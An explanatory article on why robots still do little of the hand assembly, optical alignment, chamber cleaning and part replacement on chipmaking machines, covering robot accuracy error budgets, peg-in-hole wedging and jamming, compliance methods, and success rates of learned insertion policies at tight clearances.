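# Limits of robots in assembling, aligning and servicing chipmaking machines

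## The work that technicians do on chipmaking machines

Factories called fabs build computer chips layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Finishing a wafer can take up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. Nearly every step happens inside a chipmaking machine, which the industry calls a "tool". The companies that design and build these machines, known as toolmakers, include ASML in the Netherlands, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Technicians assemble the machines largely by hand and keep them running for decades afterwards. Robots do little of this work, although they have long moved the wafers.

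Two machines show most of what the work involves. One is the lithography scanner, which prints the circuit pattern. It shines light through or off a master pattern (the mask, or reticle), focuses a shrunken image on a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, then shifts the wafer slightly and prints again. The most advanced scanners, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanners work in a near-vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

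A plasma etcher removes material wherever the printed pattern leaves it exposed. The wafer lies in a sealed process chamber, which the machine fills with reactive gas at low pressure. An electric field turns the gas into a plasma of ions and reactive fragments that eat away the exposed film. The process also leaves residue on the chamber walls and wears down the parts around the wafer, so the etcher regularly needs cleaning and new parts.

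### From the module to the fab

A scanner starts out as separate modules. In Wilton, Connecticut, more than 1,300 manufacturing employees work on modules such as the stage and handler that carry the reticle, and more than 400 in San Diego make light sources and related modules, according to ASML's *No two days are alike in this fast-paced precision cleanroom environment*. Suppliers also do a large share of the handwork, as ASML buys in about 80% of its bill of materials (ASML, 2025). Technicians in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, join the modules into a complete machine and test it, a stage called system integration.

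Technicians then take the machine partly apart again because it is too large to ship whole, according to a profile of ASML by DHL, the logistics company. When Intel moved an EUV scanner from Oregon to its fab in Leixlip, Ireland, the pieces filled four Boeing 747s and more than 35 trucks. Engineers Ireland's *Fab news Intel's eagle has landed* reports that the machine has 100,000 parts, with some 40,000 bolts, 3,000 cables and over a mile of hose, and connects to the building's supplies at about 700 points. More than 100 ASML staff helped rebuild it, alongside contractors and Intel's engineers and technicians.

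The newest scanners, called "High-NA", are bigger still, with larger mirrors that print finer detail. An ASML spokesperson told reporters that the first one weighed 150,000 kilograms, came in 250 crates and took 250 engineers six months to install (Taipei Times, 2024). That is 125 person-years if all 250 worked on it full time throughout, though the true figure is probably lower. Engineers then still had to calibrate the assembled machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*.

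Servicing goes on for much longer than any of this work. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and fabs want them running day and night. Much of the service work is preventive maintenance (PM), in which technicians inspect, clean and calibrate a machine and replace parts on a schedule, before it fails.

At the end of 2025 ASML had the equivalent of 11,124 full-time staff in manufacturing and supply chain management and 10,235 in customer support and sales, together a little under half of its 44,209 people. These categories include planners and salespeople, so they overstate the number who work on machines. They also exclude suppliers' staff and the fabs' own service engineers, whom ASML also trains, according to its *Customer support* page. The support and sales figure has fallen by about 5% since 2023 while the number of machines in the field has grown.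 This is weak evidence of automation, because ASML also cut its temporary staff by two thirds over the same period.

ASML's plan to cut about 1,700 jobs in 2026 mainly affects technology and IT managers. Manufacturing and customer support will keep growing, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026). ASML told journalists in January 2026 that about 400 employees a day train at one academy near Veldhoven, where they practise on the same machines that customers have in their fabs. Applied Materials, which had about 36,500 employees in October 2025, trains its manufacturing and field staff partly with augmented and virtual reality.

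### Four families of manual work

Technicians do four kinds of work by hand: assembly, optical alignment, chamber cleaning and part replacement. Dismantling a machine is mostly assembly in reverse, and reinstalling it is mostly repeating the assembly.

**Assembly.** The duties in ASML's *EUV Assembler* vacancy are reasonably representative. The technician builds high-precision mechanical and mechatronic modules, adjusts them to drawings and specifications, and tests them for leaks, high-voltage electrical safety and correct function. The technician also swaps parts during system qualification and handles delicate surfaces. ASML asks for a vocational degree and at least a year's experience in precision work, and pays €52,500 to €59,000 a year before shift allowance. A toolmaker would have to weigh a robot against this salary and other costs.

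Closing a vacuum joint is a typical job. The technician lays a seal in its groove and looks for a fibre or a scratch across the groove, since either can let air in. The technician then lowers the cover and tightens the bolts crosswise, a little at a time, so that the seal compresses evenly. Once the air has been pumped out of the module, the technician sprays helium around the joint, and a leak detector registers any that gets through. Technicians also carry out high-voltage tests, in which they apply more than the working voltage and measure whether current escapes through the insulation.

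Other assembly work requires less precision but is more awkward. ASML's *EUV Technician Cabin Assy* vacancy is for a technician who routes and secures wiring, hoses and ducting inside the machine's cabins. Hoses have no fixed shape and rarely lie the same way twice.

**Optical alignment.** ASML's *Assembler/Dismantle technician* vacancy includes aligning parts and modules of the scanner as well as building and installing them. To align a mirror, for example, a technician turns fine screws or slips thin spacers under the mount, moving the mirror by amounts too small to see, while watching a pattern of light and dark bands on a screen. An interferometer produces the bands by combining light from the mirror with a reference beam. From the bands it computes the wavefront error, which is the light wave's departure from its ideal shape, in nanometres. The technician keeps adjusting and measuring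 until the error is small enough, a process engineers call active alignment.

It is hard to judge from outside how much of this work depends on experience. Guido Capolino, who oversaw optical production at Wilton, told Wolff Zatezalo that the process there "is not absolute" and draws on the team's skill and knowledge (*Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*, 2020). However, he was talking about making optical parts, and aligning them is a different job with a clearer numerical target.

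**Chamber cleaning.** To clean an etcher, a technician flushes out the hazardous gas, brings the chamber up to atmospheric pressure, opens the lid and lifts out the removable parts. The technician then wipes the chamber, including corners and around ports, using lint-free cloths and a solvent or purified water, and looks for residue, flakes about to come loose and damage to the wall's protective coating. After pumping the chamber down again, the technician closes it off and watches a pressure gauge. If the pressure climbs too fast, that suggests a leak or trapped moisture. A wall that looks clean may still shed particles, so the technician finally runs a test wafer through the machine, and an inspection instrument counts the particles the wafer has picked up.

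**Part replacement.** Some chamber parts, called consumable parts, wear out on a schedule. One of these, the edge ring, surrounds the wafer and keeps the plasma even out to the wafer's rim. The technician lifts off the worn ring and lowers a new one onto its seat, taking care not to knock it against anything because the rings are brittle. The new ring should lie flat, with the same gap all the way round, and a technician with a good eye can see most mistakes in its placement. To confirm the fit, the fab etches a test wafer and measures whether the plasma has removed as much material at the edge as in the centre.

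A machine's design greatly affects how hard its parts are to replace. In EUV scanners, fabs periodically have to replace a large collector mirror, which gathers light from a plasma of molten tin. A visitor to ASML's Veldhoven factory in 2019 reported for EUV Litho that the company had added doors to its latest model to make the mirror easier to reach. On earlier models, technicians had to take apart much of the scanner to replace it. ASML had also changed the tin supply so that users could add solid bars without depressurizing the chamber.

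### Cleanrooms

All four kinds of work take place in or around cleanrooms, and a robot would have to meet the same conditions as the people. ISO (2015), the international standards body, defines a cleanroom as a room that controls and classifies the concentration of airborne particles, and whose design and operation limit the particles that enter, arise or stay inside. Its standard, ISO 14644-1, sets nine classes, of which class 1 is the cleanest. The limits follow a formula:

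C = 10^N × (0.1/D)^2.08

C is the largest permitted number of particles of size D or larger per cubic metre of air. N is the class number, and D is in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). For class 5 and particles of 0.5 micrometres, 0.1/0.5 is 0.2, and 0.2 to the power 2.08 is about 0.03517. Multiplying by 10^5 gives about 3,517, and the table in Engineering ToolBox's *Clean Rooms* lists the rounded limit of 3,520. Each step up in class number allows ten times as many particles. Doubling the particle size cuts the permitted number by a factor of about four.

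According to Wolff Zatezalo, ASML's cleanrooms in the Netherlands meet class 1, which allows ten particles of 0.1 micrometres per cubic metre. NASA assembled the James Webb Space Telescope in a class 7 room, which allows a million times as many under the formula that defines the classes. People constantly shed skin and fibres, so technicians wear suits that cover them from head to toe. Robot arms also shed particles, from their motors, bearings and cables.

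### What is already automated

Robots routinely take wafers from sealed pods, pass them into chipmaking machines and put them back after processing. In most large modern fabs, vehicles on ceiling rails carry the pods between machines. By 2020 the market for robots built into chipmaking machines was on course to pass $1 billion a year, according to *Cleanroom Robot Market Moves in Sync with Semiconductor Equipment* (West, 2020). Etchers used 40% of those robots, and deposition machines, which coat the wafer, used 36%. Some work in ordinary cleanroom air and others in a vacuum.

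Volume largely explains why wafer handling was automated first. ASML's NXE:3800E scanner processes 220 wafers an hour, or about one every 16 seconds. The wafers all have the same diameter, and the robot fetches them from positions that engineers have taught it. ASML sold 535 systems across all its models in 2025, fewer than the number of wafers one NXE:3800E processes in three hours. Cutting two seconds from a wafer transfer saves that time millions of times, whereas automating the fitting of one hose on one model might save work only a few dozen times before the design changes. In the assembler and dismantler vacancy, ASML asks for people who are comfortable with "dynamic, non-repetitive work".

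Robots do a few of the building jobs. Wolff Zatezalo describes robotic equipment in San Diego that melts, polishes and glues the glass nozzle that feeds tin droplets into the EUV source. Making one small part repeatedly looks more like wafer handling than system integration. Lam Research introduced a robot in 2024 for certain maintenance jobs on the company's own machines. ASML has so far used AI in its factories and field service mostly to advise people, and technicians still carry out the recommended work. ASML's *Financial performance* report for 2025 mentions software that helps to sequence production, and diagnostics that make preventive maintenance more efficient.

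### Terms for what a robot does

Suppose a robot had to push a steel pin into a hole in one of these modules. It would use its **end effector**, the device at the end of its arm, which may be a gripper, a hand or a powered tool. On a wafer robot, the end effector is usually a thin flat blade.

**Repeatability** is how closely a robot returns to a position it has already visited. **Absolute accuracy** is how closely it reaches a position given only as coordinates, and it is usually much worse. The controller computes the arm's pose from a model of its links and joints, and small errors in the model push the arm off target by the same amount every time. An engineer can avoid this error by guiding the arm to the right spot once and storing the position, as is done with wafers, but this doesn't work when a part arrives in a slightly different place each time.

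A person can also steer the arm remotely in real time, which is called **teleoperation**. Or the robot can run a **learned policy**, a neural network trained on human demonstrations or by trial and error to turn camera images and other sensor readings into motions.

The gap between the parts is the **clearance**. A 10.00-millimetre pin in a 10.02-millimetre hole has a clearance of 0.02 millimetres, and a robot that misses by more than that will press metal against metal. **Compliance**, the controlled give in the robot's wrist, joints or software, lets the pin shift under the contact forces and slide into the hole. A stiff arm with no compliance may jam the pin or scratch the hole, while a technician feels the resistance, eases off and tries a slightly different angle.

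## Why precise positioning is not enough to fit parts together

A good industrial arm returns to a stored position within a few hundredths of a millimetre, thousands of times a day, but it may still fail to insert a pin that a technician can insert in seconds. Repeatability error is only one source of misalignment between the pin and the hole, and once the two touch, friction can stop even a pin that is almost perfectly placed.

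### Adding up the errors

Industrial arms can return to the same position to within 0.01 to 0.1 mm, depending on the robot, according to *Down to a human hair* (Wahrburg, Moberg and colleagues, 2024), an article from the robot maker ABB. Without calibration, their absolute error can be 8 to 15 mm, because the link lengths and joint zeros in the controller's model are slightly wrong and the arm bends under load.

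Calibration removes most of this error. An engineer sends the arm to many points, uses a laser tracker to measure where it ends up, and adjusts the model to match. On the GoFa 5, a small ABB arm designed to work beside people, calibration left an average error of 0.23 mm and a maximum of 0.47 mm. Extra sensors on the output side of the gearboxes cut these errors to 0.10 mm and 0.23 mm.

*A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics* (Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues, 2026) reports still higher accuracy with a KUKA KR30-3, an arm with a reach of two metres. Correcting the geometry reduced its average error from about 7.6 mm to 0.102 mm. When the researchers also modelled bending, gear errors and thermal expansion, the average fell to 0.027 mm, with a maximum of 0.097 mm. However, they warmed the arm up first and approached every point from the same direction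 to avoid play in the gears. An arm reaching around pipes inside a half-built module could not always approach from the same direction.

The two measures can be hard to tell apart on a data sheet. ABB's *Product specification IRB 760* (2021) uses "pose accuracy" to mean the robot's distance from a position that someone has taught it by hand. A buyer could easily mistake this for absolute accuracy.

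Even a perfectly accurate arm needs the right coordinates for the hole. If a camera supplies them, an engineer has to work out exactly where the camera sits relative to the arm, a step called hand-eye calibration. *PlaneHEC* (2025) reports a calibration error of 3.35 mm with a depth camera, on an arm that returns to the same position within 0.05 mm. *3D Hand-Eye Calibration for Collaborative Robot Arm* (2025) reports average errors of 1.29 mm and 0.39° in a simulation, which leaves out some of the flaws of real cameras. *Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions* (2026) reports a smaller error of ±0.35 mm. In that study, the robot pricked graph paper with a needle at points chosen in the camera image, and the engineers used a grid of reference points to correct the remaining misses.

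The pin may also shift as the gripper closes on it. *Autonomous Robotic Assembly* (2024) uses a neural network, trained on offsets of up to 10 mm, to estimate this shift from images produced by touch sensors in the fingers. Slip depends on the gripper and the part, so there is no standard figure for it. Even a 0.1° tilt in the fingers moves the tip of a 50 mm pin by 0.09 mm.

Parts vary in size too. For a 20 mm pin that should slide closely in its hole, a common choice in the ISO system of fits (H7/g6) permits any clearance from 0.007 to 0.041 mm, and the hole's location has its own tolerance. Finally, arms expand as they warm. Tobuschat and colleagues fitted expansion rates of 13 to 32 micrometres per metre per degree to their arm's links. At a rate of 20 micrometres, a metre of arm that warms by 2°C grows by 0.04 mm. Cleanrooms keep the air at a steady temperature, but the arm's motors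 heat it from inside.

The table combines these errors for a small, well-calibrated arm that finds the hole with a camera.

| Source of error | Size (mm) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute accuracy of the arm | 0.10 | GoFa 5 with extra sensors, average |
| Camera calibration | 0.35 | Needle test, after correction |
| Slip in the grasp | 0.10 | Assumed |
| Location of the hole in the part | 0.02 | Assumed |
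| Thermal expansion | 0.04 | One metre of arm, 2°C warmer |
| Plain sum | 0.61 | All errors in the same direction |
| Root of the summed squares | 0.38 | Independent errors |

Independent errors rarely all point the same way, so the lower total is the fairer estimate. It is still rough, partly because the needle test includes some error from the arm itself, but leaving out the first row only reduces the total to 0.37 mm.

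A clearance of 0.05 mm allows the pin to sit 0.025 mm off centre before it touches the side. The likely error is about 15 times that. If a fixture holds the part in a known place and the robot needs no camera, the error falls to about 0.15 mm, which is still six times the allowed offset. *Compare Contact Model-based Control and Contact Model-free Learning* (2019), a survey of robotic insertion, puts the clearances in high-precision work at 0.02 to 0.2 mm and says they can be smaller than the robot's accuracy. Position control alone therefore cannot fit these parts together, as *Fast Skill Learning for Variable Compliance Robotic Assembly* (2019) also concludes.

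When a robot is taught a position and parts always arrive in the same place, as in wafer handling, only repeatability matters, and the GoFa's 0.02 mm is just within 0.025 mm. But if the hole's location also varies by 0.02 mm from part to part, the combined error is 0.028 mm, which exceeds 0.025 mm.

### How a pin gets stuck

Whitney's MIT lecture notes, *Rigid Part Mating* (2004), divide an insertion into phases. The pin approaches the hole and slides down the bevel at the hole's mouth, then touches the hole at one point. If the pin is tilted, it touches at two points as it goes deeper, with its tip against one wall and its side against the opposite edge of the mouth. If all goes well, it then straightens and slides the rest of the way in along the wall.

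Most of the trouble comes during two-point contact. Let D be the diameter of the hole, d the diameter of the pin, l the depth of the tip and θ the tilt in radians. The clearance ratio is:

c = (D − d)/D

A tilted pin takes up more of the hole's width than an upright one. At two-point contact it fills the hole exactly, so D = d cos θ + l sin θ. For small tilts this becomes D − d ≈ lθ, or:

l/D ≈ c/θ

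So the greater the tilt, the shallower the depth at which the second contact occurs.

Friction then determines whether the pin can get stuck. A surface pushes back at right angles to itself, but friction can turn that force aside by an angle whose tangent is at most µ, the coefficient of friction. The two contact points are about d apart across the hole and l apart along it. If l is less than µd, each contact can push directly towards the other, and the pin can lodge between the walls like a strut. Engineers call this **wedging**. Substituting l ≈ cD/θ, and treating D and d as equal, gives the condition in terms of tilt:

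θ > c/µ

Whitney gives the same condition, as do Lan, Castellani and colleagues (2023) in *On the correctness of using two-dimensional representations*. They also checked whether a flat drawing of a round pin is accurate enough for this purpose. The drawing places the contact points correctly, but in three dimensions the forces can point out of its plane, which makes wedging somewhat less likely than the formula predicts.

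For a 20 mm pin with 0.01 mm of clearance, c is 0.0005. If µ is 0.2, a reasonable value for lubricated metal, the limit is 0.0025 radians, or about 0.14°. If µ is 0.6, the limit is about 0.05°. A µ of around 0.6 is plausible inside a chipmaking machine, because toolmakers keep ordinary oils and greases out of vacuum modules, where their vapours could settle on mirrors and wafers. Higher friction also increases the depth over which the pin can wedge, from the first 4 mm at µ = 0.2 to the first 12 mm at µ = 0.6.

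These are small angles for a robot. The average rotation error in the simulated hand-eye calibration, 0.39°, is nearly three times the first limit and eight times the second. A badly tilted pin can still enter the hole, at any tilt up to √(2c), here about 1.8°, and binds only afterwards.

Pushing harder makes wedging worse. Lim (2022), in *On disengaging a peg from a hole*, describes how the force deforms the pin and the hole and increases the tilt. When the force stops, the parts spring back a little and grip each other, so the pin stays stuck. A technician would shake, twist or knock it loose, but all of these are undesirable next to a polished mirror.

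**Jamming** is less serious. The pin sticks because the push is in the wrong direction to overcome friction, but the parts are not locked together. Suppose a robot pushes a pin down with 10 newtons while pressing it sideways against the wall with 20. At µ = 0.2, friction can resist with up to 4 newtons, so the pin moves. At µ = 0.6, it can resist with up to 12 newtons, so the pin stays put. With two contacts, a twisting force can also jam the pin. The robot can free it by changing the direction of the push, if it can detect which way to change it.

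### Correcting the error during contact

For fine motions, Whitney advises expecting errors and finding a way for the assembly to succeed anyway. The simplest way is a chamfer, the bevel around the mouth of the hole. A chamfer 0.5 mm wide would catch a pin that arrives 0.38 mm off centre and guide it inwards. The shape of the bevel has some effect on the energy needed to cross it. In *Compliant Part Mating and Minimum Energy Chamfer Design*, Hennessey (1982) tested two straight chamfers that took 29% and 18% more energy to cross than one with a calculated optimum slope. A chamfer doesn't correct tilt, however, and it works only if the arm or the part can give way sideways. It also causes a little rubbing, which may be unacceptable in a cleanroom because it sheds particles.

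A soft wrist can make misalignment worse. If it bends well above the pin, a sideways force on the tip swings the pin like a pendulum and tilts it further. In the mid-1970s, engineers at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts solved this with the **remote centre compliance** device, a spring-like linkage between the wrist and the gripper. Its geometry moves the centre of compliance down to the tip of the pin, so a sideways force there only shifts the pin, and a twist only turns it. Whitney presents measurements showing hardly any insertion force once the pin had crossed the chamfer.

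The device needs no sensors, computer or power, and it reacts at once. But its centre lies at a fixed distance from the wrist, so it suits pins of roughly one length. It also works best with a chamfer and can sag under a heavy part when the arm works sideways. According to Lim, existing devices withstand strong pushes but not strong pulls, which is a drawback for maintenance, where many parts have to come out before new ones go in.

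Software can provide the give instead. Under **force control**, a sensor in the wrist measures the contact force and the controller moves the arm to keep that force at a chosen value. Under **impedance control**, the controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and damper connected it to the target position. A stiff arm that yields 1 mm under 1,000 newtons would press with 380 newtons if it were 0.38 mm off target. With a software spring of 1 newton per mm, it would press with about 0.4 newtons.

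A robot that can touch things safely can learn from the contact. In *Robust Peg-in-Hole Assembly under Uncertainties via Compliant and Interactive Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2025), the robot locates a hole by repeatedly touching the board with the peg. *Accurate Pose Estimation Using Contact Manifold Sampling for Safe Peg-in-Hole Insertion* (2025) describes a similar approach for odd-shaped parts with 0.1 to 1.0 mm of clearance. After estimating where the hole is, the arm backs off slightly to avoid jamming, stiffens while it lines up the part, and then softens to push it in.

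Both methods rely on force readings to show what is wrong, but Whitney points out that friction limits how much the readings can show. A soft setting also produces weak signals and leaves the position uncertain, while a stiff one can make the arm unstable. According to *From Reach to Insert* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), controllers built on a model of one assembly often become unreliable when the shape of the hole or the clearance changes.

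Whitney also objected that arms cannot correct their position quickly enough. An arm approaching at 250 mm per second with an error of 1.3 mm would have to make corrections at up to 50 cycles per second, which he thought no arm with a useful reach could do. This limit matters on a car assembly line but much less for toolmakers. The required rate falls in proportion to speed, so at 5 mm per second one cycle per second is enough, and a company that sells a few hundred scanners a year has time to insert each pin slowly.

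If the hole has no chamfer, the robot can press the pin lightly against the surface and move it in a spiral until it drops in. With 0.05 mm of clearance, the turns of the spiral can be at most 0.05 mm apart. Covering a circle of 0.38 mm radius then takes about 9 mm of travel, or nine seconds at 1 mm per second. With the 3.35 mm camera error reported in *PlaneHEC*, the pin would scrape along the surface for about 700 mm, which would take nearly 12 minutes. The search also requires the hole to stay still. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found fixed search patterns unsuitable for putting a wrench on a nut, because the nut turns when the wrench touches it. Their robot used a learned policy, and lifted the wrench and tried again when it predicted a failure.

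### Putting the precision into the parts

A designer can also design the parts to align each other. The usual method is to fit two hardened pins, called dowels, into one part and drill matching holes in the other. Once the dowels are in the holes, the part is in the right place, however roughly someone lowered it, because the machine shop positioned the pins and holes precisely beforehand.

Two dowels are harder to insert into their holes than one. Goli, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Jamming problems and the effects of compliance in dual peg-hole disassembly*, list 13 ways in which a pair of pegs can touch a pair of holes. They also state that the pair can fit only if the spacing of the pegs and the spacing of the holes differ by no more than the sum of the two radial clearances. For two 20 mm dowels, each with 0.01 mm of clearance on the diameter, this limit is 0.01 mm. An aluminium part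 on a steel base, with dowels half a metre apart, would reach the limit if both warmed by about 2°C, because aluminium expands about twice as much as steel. Designers therefore often make one of the holes a slot, so that the first dowel fixes the position and the second only prevents rotation.

A **kinematic mount** avoids tight holes. A rigid object can move in six independent ways, three sliding and three turning, so six points of contact are exactly enough to fix it in place. In a common design, three balls under the part rest in three V-shaped grooves, and each ball touches its groove at two points. A person or robot can lower the part a millimetre or more off target, and the part's weight or a spring pulls it into the same position each time. Well-made mounts can repeat to about a micrometre, far better than the repeatability of the arm that lowers the part.

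These mounts also have drawbacks. Their small contact points carry limited loads and wear with use, and friction can leave a ball resting slightly up the side of its groove. A mount repeats its position whether or not that position is correct, so someone has to adjust it at least once. In optics, that final adjustment relies on measuring light and goes down to nanometres. The main drawback is that the designer has to include the mount from the start, so it doesn't help with the thousands of machines already in fabs without one.

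### Are robots more precise than people?

In free space, robots can position things more precisely than human hands. Tremor alone moves an unsupported hand by about a tenth of a millimetre, and nobody could return a fingertip to the same point within 0.02 mm all day. In one of ABB's tests, a GoFa robot with extra sensors moved a 2.0 mm probe through 2.2 mm gaps between metal cans without touching them, which a person would find very hard. With conventional control, the robot touched a can.

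A robot can be worse than a person at reaching a place it has never visited. An uncalibrated arm can be a centimetre off, while a person looking at the hole gets within about a millimetre. Positioning precision is also a misleading measure of the ability to fit parts together. Technicians close fits of 0.01 mm with hands that are steady only to about 0.1 mm, because they don't rely on position. Meng and colleagues describe how people approach by sight and then correct by touch once the parts meet. Contact between the pin and the hole guides the pin into its final position, and the hand mainly has to avoid resisting that movement.

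A more repeatable arm would therefore help little with rigid parts. Better control during contact would help more, as would chamfers, slots and mounts in the machine itself. By contrast, absolute accuracy matters most for drilling and laser cutting, where no hole guides the tool. For those jobs, according to *A novel step-by-step procedure for the kinematic calibration of robots* (2025), manufacturers may still prefer conventional machine tools, even though they cost more and are less flexible.

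## Learned assembly skills and how often they succeed

Engineers traditionally program a robot's behaviour during contact by hand, choosing a search pattern and the arm's stiffness. Many researchers now use learned policies instead. In one of the best results of 2026, such policies fitted pegs into holes with 0.02 mm of clearance, about as tight as a closely fitting dowel, in 75 of 80 attempts. A robot that fails once in every 16 steps would almost never finish a job with hundreds of steps.

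### How a robot learns to fit parts together

Training often starts with imitation. A person teleoperates the robot through the task many times while a computer records the camera images, the arm's positions and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to predict the commands from the images and positions. Meng and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of five peg shapes and used them to train a diffusion policy, which refines random motions in several passes into a short sequence like one a person would choose.

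Imitation works well as long as the robot stays close to situations in the demonstrations. Small errors take it into situations that no demonstration covers, where its next motion is usually worse. In a tight hole, the contact forces can also shift the peg in the gripper. A policy trained only on successful insertions has not learned to recover from such a shift.

Many researchers therefore add **reinforcement learning**, in which the robot practises and receives a reward when it succeeds. In Meng's experiments, a person marked each attempt with a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward:

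J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over many attempts. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so earlier success is worth more. For example, with ten steps a second and a γ of 0.98, success after five seconds is worth 0.36 and success after ten seconds is worth 0.13.

Many algorithms train two networks side by side, an actor that chooses the motions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from them. Because the reward comes only at the end of an attempt, the actor relies on the critic's estimates to learn which earlier motions helped.

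Practising on a real robot is slow and can break things, so a person often watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck. The algorithm also learns from these corrections. The best-known example of this human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is HIL-SERL, from 2024. *VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that HIL-SERL reached nearly perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, using a small network trained for one task at a time. Researchers have since added touch sensing, moved the practice into simulation, and replaced the small network with a large pre-trained one.

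Meng and colleagues added touch through sensors in the fingers that measure forces and torques. The readings depend on how the gripper holds the peg, so the researchers subtract the reading taken just after the grasp. They give the result only to the critic, while the actor works from camera images. After about 30 minutes of practice with human corrections, the robot could usually insert a peg without help.

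Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, trained their policies entirely in simulation, without demonstrations. The policies' inputs included the force on the fingertips. Because a simulation never matches reality exactly, the researchers varied the friction, the stiffness of the arm, the sensor noise and the error in the hole's recorded position between attempts. In some attempts they also switched off the force reading. A policy that copes with these variations is more likely to work on a real robot.

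The design of the reward also matters. A policy rewarded only for lowering the peg tends to push down before the peg is over the hole. Ma and colleagues multiplied the reward for depth by e^(−κd), where d is the peg's sideways distance from its target and κ is a constant, so pushing down earns much reward only near the target. With a simulated hexagonal peg and 0.1 mm of clearance, training with this reward led to 98% success. A more common reward left the success rate near zero unless the researchers first trained the policy on a shallower target.

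On the real robot, the learned policy sets a new target position 15 times a second. An impedance controller, which updates 1,000 times a second, pulls the robot toward that target like a spring. The policy therefore still relies on older methods of compliance.

### Success rates by clearance

Meng and colleagues compared three methods at three clearances. In each trial, the robot had to pick up a peg from a random place in a 5 cm square and insert it into a fixed hole. They ran 15 trials for each of five shapes, so each combined percentage is based on 75 trials.

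In *ReTac-ACT*, Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by imitation alone but gave it both cameras and touch. Small cameras inside the soft fingertips film how their surface deforms on contact, and the network learns to rely less on vision and more on touch as the parts meet. The researchers used 50 to 100 demonstrations for each clearance and tested only round pegs, with 20 trials per result. They compared their policy with ACT, the cameras-only method it builds on, and with a diffusion policy.

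The table shows the results on real robots.

| Clearance (mm) | Study | Imitation, cameras only | Reinforcement learning, no touch | Best method with touch or force | Trials per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ruan and colleagues | 40% | – | 90% | 20 |
| 1.5 | Meng and colleagues | 76% | 97% | 97% | 75 |
| 0.25 | Meng and colleagues | 24% | 79% | 95% | 75 |
| 0.1 | Ruan and colleagues | 15% | – | 80% | 20 |
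| 0.05 | Meng and colleagues | 0% | 52% | 67% | 75 |
| 0.02 | Ma and colleagues | – | 56% | 94% | 80 |

Within each study, success falls as the clearance shrinks, and it falls fastest for imitation without touch. In Meng's results, touch made no difference at 1.5 mm but raised success from 52% to 67% at 0.05 mm. With 75 trials, the true rate for the better method could be from about 55% to 76%. At 0.05 mm, the round peg did worst, with 7 successes in 15 trials, and the triangular peg did best, with 14. This is odd, because a round peg doesn't need turning to the right angle, but 15 trials are too few to conclude much.

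Part of the gap between 80% and 15% in Ruan's results comes from failures to pick up the peg. ACT failed to pick it up in 40% of trials at every clearance, and the diffusion policy, which scored 0% at 0.1 mm, failed to pick it up in 70%. When ACT did pick up the peg, it succeeded in 25% of insertions at 0.1 mm, still far below 80%. Adding touch can also lower the success rate if the network combines it badly with vision. When the researchers removed the part of the network that lets the two inputs influence each other, success at 3 mm dropped to 5%, lower than ACT's rate without touch.

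Ma's robot succeeded more often at 0.02 mm (94%) than Meng's did at 0.05 mm (67%) because it had an easier task. It started each trial with the peg already in its gripper, and a person had guided the arm to the hole beforehand to record the position. The gripper also always pointed straight down, so the policy never had to correct a tilt, which is the main cause of wedging. When the researchers shifted the recorded position of a hexagonal hole by 2 to 3 mm, the policy with force feedback succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, and the one without it in 7 of 15. A robot that had to find the hole by camera would also face position errors, though good calibration would make them much smaller.

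### A common test for robots

Laboratories usually make their own pegs and holes, which makes their results hard to compare. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to address this. Researchers at Rice University, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other institutions designed it. Each team receives the same set of parts and runs the test in its own laboratory. Software registers every attempt before it begins and limits how many a team can make, so teams cannot keep retrying and submit only their best run. The team films the attempt with a one-time code in view, and judges check the recording. According to NIST's *Spotlight* (2026), AI software scores the attempt first, and experts then check the score.

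The peg test has 20 holes, one for each combination of five shapes and four clearances (3, 1, 0.1 and 0.02 mm). The pegs are stainless steel, and the board is transparent acrylic, which is hard for cameras to see. Ma and colleagues were the first to score 20 out of 20. They trained one policy per shape in simulation at 0.1 mm clearance, then used it at all four clearances. A person reported the status of each task to the system, but the robot made all the insertion motions itself.

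This is the best evidence so far that a learned policy can handle very tight fits outside its developers' own set-up. However, the board's makers allow manufacturing errors of up to 0.02 mm, as large as the tightest clearance, so the true gap in those holes may differ a lot from the nominal one. Twenty successes are also too few to establish high reliability, since a robot that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row.

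Ma and colleagues also tested how well a skill carries over to unfamiliar parts. They took the policy trained on a simulated hexagonal peg and, without further training, used it to insert a USB plug, two mains plugs, a power connector and three connectors from electric-car batteries, and to mesh a gear. It succeeded in 152 of 160 trials. They had chosen this policy because it carried over best in simulation. On average, policies succeeded in 94% of simulated trials on the shape and clearance they were trained on, but in only 71% on another shape with the same clearance. A policy trained on a triangular peg succeeded with an L-shaped one in 33% of simulated trials.

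### What general robot models add

Each policy described so far learned one narrow skill. A **general robot model** learns from images, text and recordings of many robots doing many tasks, and a person can then tell it in words what to do. Engineers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations of the particular job. The π models from the American company Physical Intelligence are among the best known.

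Broadly trained models can still be poor at precise insertion. In Ruan and colleagues' test, a fine-tuned version of π0.5, a 2025 model, had no touch sensing and got the peg into a hole with 3 mm of clearance in only 20% of trials, partly because it failed to pick up the peg in 55% of them.

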